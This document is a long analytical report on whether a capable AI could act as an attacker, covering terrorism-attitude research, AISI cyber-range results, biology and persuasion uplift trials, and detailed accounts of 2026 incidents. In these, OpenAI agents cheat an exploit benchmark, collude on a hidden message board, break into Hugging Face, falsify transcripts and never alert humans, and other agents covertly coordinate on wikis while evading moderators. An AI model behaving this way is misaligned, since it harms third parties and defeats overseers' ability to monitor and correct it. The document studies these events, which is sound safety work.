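Russia's reaction in 1999 was unusually large. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. It converted their results into correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Terrorism correlated at 0.126 with hostility towards other groups, 0.131 with a shift towards conservative attitudes and 0.090 with rallying round the nation and its leaders.

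These effects are small. A correlation of 0.131 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's attitudes. In Godefroidt's example, someone who feels neutral about the Republican Party rates it 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and terrorism would raise that rating to about 57 on average.

Even these averages may exaggerate the effect of attacks. Nearly half of the studies surveyed people only once, and many of them compared people who felt more threatened by terrorism with people who felt less threatened. People who already favoured harsh policies might also worry more about terrorism, which would produce a correlation even if no attack had changed their minds. In studies based on exposure to a specific act of violence, the correlation fell to 0.044 for hostility to other groups (not statistically significant) and to 0.072 for the conservative shift.

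The average rally effect depends heavily on studies of the United States and of the September 2001 attacks. Godefroidt's average was 0.155 in the United States, 0.053 in most other places and 0.004 in Israel, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Studies of the September 2001 attacks averaged 0.224, and the rest averaged 0.061. She also found signs that researchers had published positive results on rallying more readily than negative ones, so the true effect might be smaller.

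*Do Jihadist Terrorist Attacks Cause Changes in Institutional Trust?* raises similar doubts, treating attacks in different countries as natural experiments. Across all the attacks combined, no measure of trust changed significantly. Trust rose in at least some institutions after attacks in the Netherlands in 2004, Israel in 2012 and France in 2015, did not change after attacks in Germany in 2015 and France in 2018, and fell substantially after an attack in Russia in 2012.

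In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez used more than 170 studies of Islamist attacks to test whether people get used to terrorism. After allowing for differences between the attacks and between the studies, they found no significant decline in the effects over time, and little sign that earlier attacks had weakened the reaction to later ones. Godefroidt's figures for rallying do decline over the years, but the exceptional reaction to September 2001, near the start of the period, may explain much of that.

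The claim that terrorism unites its targets therefore looks too strong as a general rule. Attitudes usually harden a little, and support for the government rises less reliably. The reaction to the September 2001 attacks suggests that a very destructive attack might have a larger effect, although one event cannot show how the reaction grows with the damage. The evidence also covers a narrow range of attackers and countries. About 61 percent of Godefroidt's estimates concern Islamist terrorism and 2 percent concern the extreme right, and only seven of the 326 studies come from outside Western countries and Israel.

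Even a small shift in attitudes could affect policy by deciding a close election or strengthening politicians who already opposed concessions. Abrahms, in an exchange with Krause published by H-Diplo/ISSF, argues that terrorism makes successful bargaining less likely because it strengthens hardliners. A few more hardliners in the right positions could matter more to an attacker seeking a concession than the average voter's opinion.

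### Attacks that divided the public

In Israeli elections, the same violence can push voters in different directions. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2008) found that attacks around an election tended to increase support for right-wing parties, especially where the attacks happened. But support for left-wing parties rose when the violence was outside a voter's own area. Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff (2014) found more support for the right in areas within range of rockets from Gaza, which suggests that the threat alone can have a similar effect.

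Eric Gould and Klor (2009) found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians. Support for concessions fell only when the violence passed a threshold it rarely reached, and they concluded that terrorism "appear[s] to be strategically effective" in this respect. This result is hard to fit with Abrahms's theory, under which attacks on civilians should make concessions look useless. It does not necessarily conflict with the voting studies, because someone may want a tough government and also think that a piece of territory is no longer worth the deaths.

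A government may not make a concession even if the public supports it, and *The effectiveness of terrorism* calls the overall picture complex. Still, the threshold could help explain why reactions vary. Moderate violence may make people want a dispute to end, while severe violence may convince them the attacker is a danger whatever they do. If so, an attacker that wanted concessions would have a reason to limit the harm it caused. An attacker that wanted to disempower its opponents would have less reason to stay below the threshold, but crossing it might make them resist harder.

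The Madrid bombings are the usual example of a successful attack on an electorate. They happened three days before a general election. The governing Popular Party had been leading in the polls, but the Socialists, who had promised to withdraw Spanish troops from Iraq, won. The attack gave voters a reason to turn against the government, and fear of more attacks might explain the result, but the government's own mistakes seem to have contributed a lot to its defeat. It had already been losing support, and it angered many voters by insisting after the bombings that ETA was to blame. By one estimate, up to 1.7 million people were motivated to vote who otherwise would not have.

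*The Political Consequences of Terrorism* (2012), a study of 18 parliamentary democracies from the late 1960s to 2003, found that attacks from abroad made some governments more likely to collapse early but not others. Right-wing governments held on to power better than left-wing ones. A divided or discredited government could therefore give an attacker more opportunities than a popular one. But bringing down a cabinet falls far short of disempowering a state, which normally keeps its police, army and civil service when ministers change.

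Some groups try to divide the public by provoking the government into repression. James Walsh and James Piazza found that states that torture, imprison or kill people unlawfully suffer more terrorism. They suggest that angry citizens give the authorities less information, and that such states get less help from abroad. But repression does not always help the attacker. E-International Relations cites a study that linked American drone strikes in Pakistan with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, despite strong public opposition to the strikes.

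A human group that provokes repression hopes to gain recruits and sympathy, but it may be too weak to survive the crackdown. An attacker that needed no recruits would gain less from public anger, though it could still benefit if people stopped helping the authorities. It would also need the government to overreact. A government that responded carefully could keep its citizens' cooperation, and the attacker could not directly prevent that by becoming more disciplined or skilled.

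## Controlled tests of what AI adds to an attacker's skill

Many attacks fail for lack of skill before the public has anything to react to, though even a skilled attacker cannot force a government to overreact. AI could ease this shortage of skill by advising beginners or by doing the expert's work itself. A capable AI attacker would mostly do the work itself, but some of the best experiments measure only how well AI advises beginners. How much AI adds also depends on whether an attack needs computer, laboratory or social skills.

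### Breaking into computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures their hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model gets network access and a goal, then works without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

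In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

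Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. Even if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would come out this far ahead nearly one time in five. But other models soon reached a similar level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and by July two later models were close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

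These networks were easy targets. AISI had built weaknesses into them and arranged these in a chain that led to the goal. The networks had no security staff or defensive tools. Models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the ranges tested technical skill but not operational security. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

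AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, has stronger security controls, and contains no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The table shows how often each model reached the final goal of a range.

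| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

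The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

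The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A human group would struggle to recruit the scarce experts who do similar work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168.

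### From a simulation to a defended network

Zero Energy was harder than The Last Ones, but it left out much of what a real intruder would face. Its machines had automated protection, but there was no human or AI to investigate alarms and respond. Some of Windows's built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be reachable only after a break-in, although the models still had no login details.

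In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or better supporting software might have produced stronger results.

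AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. This is an important difference from real conditions for an AI-assisted attacker, who would have to get past those safeguards when using a public version. It matters less for an AI system acting on its own aims, since safeguards that screen users' requests may do little when no user is making requests. The company's monitoring could still catch such a system while it ran on the company's servers.

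Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the security company ran with OpenAI, using challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, a large improvement on the 34 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol one generation earlier, but it still failed 62 percent of them.

An attacker may not need the best model, either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot monitor it. In July 2026 the strongest open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

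At such prices, a capable AI attacker with enough computing power could run hundreds of copies of itself for less than the salary of one expert. It would have little trouble finding skilled hackers, so the material limits of access and computing power would hold it back more than a shortage of people would.

Tests on the ranges also end once the model reaches its goal. An attacker trying to disempower an opponent would have to keep its access while the defenders shut down machines, changed passwords and restored backups. No one has yet used a range to test whether a model could do this. Running many copies might help, but the copies could all fail together.

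### Laboratory work

AI models also outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols for laboratory experiments and at troubleshooting, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is less clear how much this knowledge helps someone carry out the experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant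 was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The trial therefore showed no advantage from AI on its main measure, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

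Other measures favoured the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

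More than half of the internet group succeeded with cells without a mentor, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some of the tacit knowledge that held back past weapons programmes may be easier to pass on by video than the historical cases suggest. However, very few participants completed the whole sequence, so learning one manual skill was usually not enough.

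### Advising a beginner and running a laboratory

Hong's trial measured what beginners can do with an AI adviser. The participants decided when to consult it, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used AI more did no better with the cells. An expert would have asked to see the cells and would have noticed when an answer made no sense.

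An AI system in charge of a laboratory could require photographs and measurements at every step and decide for itself what to try next. It might get better results even from the same beginners, and better still from a trained technician or from machines that followed its instructions exactly. The trial tested none of these arrangements, so its small effect does not show that an expert AI would fail.

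A second experiment suggests that the beginners were indeed part of the problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Yet the AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

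But the models in Hong's trial also made mistakes. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and putting the same models in charge would not have corrected that. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but no published trial of this kind seems to have used 2026 models, so it is unknown how much the improvement since 2025 would help with lab work.

Hong's trial also removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from suppliers, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. They practised separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project. Aum Shinrikyo struggled with these obstacles, and neither experiment measures whether an expert AI would handle them better.

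An AI attacker would benefit most from directing a trained technician, but this would bring back part of the original shortage, because there are fewer technicians than beginners and a technician is more likely to realise what the work is for. Using machines instead would replace this difficulty with a material limit.

### Persuading and deceiving people

An AI attacker that needed helpers would have to win them over, probably by text. AI is already better than people at some forms of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations in which an AI model or a human tried to change a stranger's mind, mostly about British political issues. The strangers did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared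 in advance and could win bonuses.

Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Even after the debaters practised against the same AI and studied what it would have written in their place, AI moved opinions about four points more than they did.

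The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI models wrote almost 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 under the restriction. Participants were poor judges of whether these claims were true, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

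The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give up money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the first.

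Persuading somebody to join an attack is much harder than persuading the study's participants. They were paid volunteers who risked at most £1, and nobody asked them to break the law or keep a secret. A recruit would risk prison or death and would have to stay committed for weeks or months. An AI system could keep talking to the recruit, and repeated conversations might make the persuasion fade more slowly, but the study did not test this.

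The results are more relevant to deceiving helpers who do not know what they are helping with. Collecting a parcel or renting a storeroom looks like an ordinary task, so the AI only has to give a believable reason for it. Participants could not spot false claims in these conversations, which suggests that many people would accept a false reason. But the participants had little reason to check what they heard, whereas a helper might become suspicious once he saw what was in the parcel.

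Being more persuasive also does not help the attacker work out whom it is safe to approach. Suppose, using invented figures, that one stranger in 100 would agree to an obviously criminal task and one in 200 would report the request to the police. An attacker that wanted ten helpers would have to approach about 1,000 people, and about five of them would report it. If it were twice as persuasive, it would need to approach only about 500, but two or three of them would still report it. An undercover agent would pretend to be persuaded, so a better argument would not expose him.

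### What terrorists have gained from AI so far

Terrorists have gained much less from AI than these tests might suggest. Three security scholars who reviewed the question for the Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026 found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. They agree that it makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but found little evidence that it has given terrorists new methods of attack or that chatbots can automate radicalisation, which usually depends on personal relationships. They also note that nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

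One of their explanations is that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters. Jihadist groups may also have less use for AI in propaganda, because followers who respect traditional religious authority are unlikely to accept an algorithm as a substitute.

The experiments show what a model or its user can do when given a task and the equipment. The review covers what existing groups have done, which also depends on their habits and on whether they saw any need for AI. A group that can already make a working bomb may ignore a tool that would help it do something harder. The review also came out before the December results on Zero Energy, so the record it covers could not reflect models that strong.

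The review concerns attackers who use AI, and several of its reasons for doubt would not apply to a capable AI attacker. Such an attacker would have no followers to offend by relying on a machine and would not need to learn an unfamiliar tool. Other reasons would still apply. The scholars point out that people filter messages through their existing beliefs, and that attention becomes scarcer as machines produce more to read. An AI system seeking public support would face both problems, however well it wrote. The scholars also expect chemical and biological weapons to keep requiring great skill, and Hong's trial gives no reason to think that an AI adviser alone can supply it.

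## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a running copy of a model that can act on a computer, for example by executing commands. The break-in is the best evidence on whether many copies would keep one another's secrets, follow a common plan or recover from a setback. Most tests of skill cannot measure this because they give one model a task and let it work alone.

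OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack. Two were from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a group that hardly any agent refused to join and that made little effort to hide from people.

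### How the attack began

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way, and the agents assigned those programs began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all got software from the same internal server. Late on 8 July, one agent worked out that it could leave messages there, and its request for help started the attack's main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

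One of them soon suggested how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and another confirmed that the method worked. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days on schemes to fool the check they expected. This looks like a correlated failure, since most of the agents were copies of one model and relied on the same paper and messages.

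The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for details of the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent got the company's servers to release private files. By the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the servers, and by early on 12 July the agents had reached private code and database records.

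About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, but some of the others had stopped running before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90 percent soon joined, though some may have helped only briefly.

### Nobody told a human

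A human group that grew this fast would be easy to infiltrate and would probably contain people with doubts. Informants and tips exposed almost half of the foiled human plots in the older counts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, and none did.

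The agents stayed silent about the attack even though they often wrote that it was outside the scope of their task. One explained its decision to continue by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only one agent is known to have refused to take part, because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

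In one case an objection did stop an agent from acting. The agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. The second agent appears to be the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so its scruples apparently did not extend to hacking.

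When agents considered telling someone, they usually dropped the idea because reporting was not their task or because they saw no user to tell. They did not look for another way to reach someone, although the email account shows that they could have contacted people. Some instead reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. One posted a call for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

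Most of these agents seem never to have considered informing on the group, whereas a loyal conspirator knows that he could talk and decides against it. Their silence protected the group just as well as loyalty would have, but developers might be able to change this habit by training agents to report wrongdoing and giving them an obvious place to do so.

The absence of any report is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 1,300 agents decided independently and none informed, the true rate of informing could be as high as about one in 430, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a group of 700 would have about an 80 percent chance of containing at least one informer. These agents were mostly copies of one model and could read one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the 1,300 transcripts are weaker evidence than 1,300 independent decisions would be.

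### What the agents gave up for one another

In Shapiro's model, a leader cannot be fully honest with an operative who wants something different. On the board, agents shared their discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Only a few agents made their help conditional on getting help in return. In the earlier experiment, agents running on o3 often planned to withhold information. Two models from the same company can therefore behave very differently, although these agents' situations differed too.

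Most of the agents on the board had good reason to cooperate because they had the same goal. The table shows the reasons found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
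| Credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model assigned these reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check them closely. If the assigned reasons are roughly right, nearly every agent expected to learn something useful for its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The high rate of joining is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would have behaved if the group's aim had conflicted with their own.

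The sacrifices some agents made are better evidence. Several volunteered to disable the program they had to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they would almost certainly fail. Another agent agreed to try to force its own system to restart, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. The others waited for it to report back, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

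Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little of their computing budget left, and were sometimes insistent. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told the first agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it seems to have gone ahead.

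Many volunteers thought they were giving up very little, because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. An agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that its prospects might already be near zero. By contrast, the agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments cancelled its attempt minutes before handing in its answer, because the experiment might have spoiled its result. In Shapiro's terms, d was small but not zero, and the coordinators dealt with this by recruiting the agents that had the least to lose.

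Another possible explanation, besides loyalty, is that the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the agents might have worked just as hard for an impostor who wrote in the same style.

### Orders, holds and mistaken identity

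The agent that started the board soon began to run out of budget. It gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Like the managers in the Sinjar papers, the coordinator left a written record of who was doing what.

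The agents invented rules to avoid getting in one another's way. An agent could post a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to stop a proposal, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. One such file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it announced a countdown. When no one objected, it uploaded the copy, and the owner thanked it on returning.

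At other times the rules failed. An agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that somebody had overwritten its team's work despite its hold. Agents also duplicated work. Two separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and nobody ever used the first. Some mistakes spread. One agent predicted on thin evidence that many of their systems were about to restart and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when it expected.

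None of this required any disloyalty, only the confusion of any large group that forms in a few days.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message, because anyone on the board could use any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that a series of messages had the same author, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. But a signature could not show who that author was, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

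An opponent could exploit this. Until the signatures appeared, an impostor on the board needed only to know a name and how the agents there wrote, whereas Yevno Azef had to win his comrades' trust in person before he could betray them. A capable AI attacker could agree on keys before it started, but these agents had met by chance and could not have done so.

### Whom the agents hid from

The agents worked hard at concealment, mostly to deceive the scorer. They developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain such falsifications. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could have missed more skilful falsifications. The agents also often discussed how to get past automated security checks.

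The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, though some gave malicious files harmless descriptions. One considered keeping a method off the board, in case too many agents used it and the company fixed the weakness. The agents discussed their plans openly on a server that OpenAI owned and in chains of thought that OpenAI recorded. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and they did not try to disguise it.

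The agents had also left detectable traces before the attack. Messages on the server go back to at least 26 June, and on 4 July the agents' heavy use of it caused an outage that led OpenAI to open a security investigation. As one would expect of a group with no informers, a trace had exposed them, but the attack still began a week later.

This carelessness is probably weak evidence of what such agents could do. They were wrong about who would judge them, and they directed their efforts at the judge they expected. An AI attacker with human opponents would have reason to direct the same efforts at those people.

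### Stopping the agents

OpenAI responded to the outage by moving to a new server on 6 July, which erased the old messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next afternoon, less than a day after the first of the new runs in the dataset began, agents were leaving messages for one another again. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set one up elsewhere on the server hours earlier. Erasing the messages had removed what the earlier agents knew, but every new copy of the model still had the tendency to look for other agents and work with them.

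The attack itself ended more abruptly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Activity fell sharply, partly because so many agents had stopped and partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer.

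On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Several did not identify the cause. One attributed the problem to heavy traffic overwhelming the service and decided to wait. Another told the board that its access had stopped working. According to OpenAI, there was no further meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

Judged on follow-up, the agents did poorly. They lost everything they had gained at Hugging Face once the company revoked their access, and they had no plan for losing their coordinators. They also ran on computers that someone else could switch off, a material limit that loyalty does not remove. But they were looking for information rather than trying to keep control of Hugging Face, and many had already switched projects in the past when one seemed unpromising.

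The shutdown did not end the wider activity either. On 13 July the remaining agents gained administrator credentials for OpenAI's software server. A later group found the message board and also began signing its messages. OpenAI reports that agents got into more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July, which the outside researchers did not examine. The group was easy to interrupt, but it kept forming again as long as OpenAI ran similar agents in similar conditions.

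### How far the July evidence reaches

The agents were trying to pass a test. They had no political aim or grievance against Hugging Face, and they could succeed without frightening or persuading anyone. The attack therefore gives evidence about organisational limits but almost no evidence about political ones.

The evidence also comes largely from one model. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, run without the filters that normally block hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on the research model, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, so outsiders cannot check whether its agents would have behaved the same way with another goal.

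Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact what they wrote. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers found no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The claim that almost no agent thought of alerting humans depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's search of the transcripts.

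### Messages on public wikis

A different test had already produced similar behaviour. In May and June, OpenAI's agents were answering timed questions about public statistics. Each ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. The agents discovered that some small German wikis accepted their edits, and they began leaving answers there for agents that had not yet reached the same question. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports a count of 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. The investigators who first described the episode think that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, according to *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a summary of their findings by the technology company noze.

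The cooperation may not have helped the agents much. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, grouped agents that had received the same questions at about the same time, and could follow the progress of 510 groups. Groups that coordinated more did not reliably get further. He could not see whether their answers were correct, so the messages may have helped in ways his measure missed. He also found 537 edits in which agents wrote about their own shutdown, but none in which they wrote about whether they were allowed to do any of this. Their private reasoning is not public, so some may have had doubts they did not post.

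These records also suggest how an opponent might steer such a group. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents tended to write on the pages most visible in the list of recent edits. A page that filled a fifth of the list drew about a fifth of their choices. Agents also used the wording they found there. When a page's usual wording differed from what agents had recently been using across the wiki, newcomers followed the page 72 percent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first, or while the others are quiet, can set the convention for later arrivals. If that also holds for plans and instructions, a few well-timed messages could mislead thousands of loyal copies.

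But copies of one model may also choose the same words without having read them. Lütje used the wiki's logs to compare newcomers who adopted a shared label with those who did not. Of the adopters, 40 percent had earlier requested another page containing the label, compared with 32 percent of the rest. Because the difference could have other causes, he withdrew his claim that the label had spread from agent to agent.

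The wiki agents were persistent too. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that moderators were deleting pages in alphabetical order, so an agent gave a backup page a name that would come last. When the activity stopped on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been permanently deleted. OpenAI had more success than the moderators. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the investigators as saying that activity plummeted a day after the company found out, probably because it intervened.

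Even then, OpenAI did not act on every warning. According to noze, a security alert on 27 June drew attention to unusual network traffic. Staff correctly traced it to the company's own evaluations, but they misjudged how serious it was and decided they did not need to stop the run. The outage on the software server came a week later.

Nobody knows how widespread this behaviour was. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. Volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but they have not confirmed much of it or linked most of the new sites to a company. As of September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. It also disputed that the activity there was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's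 *Incident 1668*.

### Other laboratories and a human-led campaign

Organisations other than OpenAI have had such incidents. Lütje notes that agents at AISI turned a code repository into a message board and left one another instructions. Anthropic has reported three cases in which agents under evaluation reached the real systems of other organisations. Unsanctioned communication therefore seems not to be limited to one company's model, although the public records of these incidents are less detailed than the one from July.

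Lütje also cites an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a way of cheating spread among a group of agents, first through a shared library and then from one agent to another. Some agents may object to the cheating on a channel they can all see, but they have less opportunity to restrain each other on a hidden channel, where they cannot see what the others are doing. The veto on the email in July fits this account, since the agent had asked for consent on a board the others could read. But the same board drew hundreds of agents into the attack.

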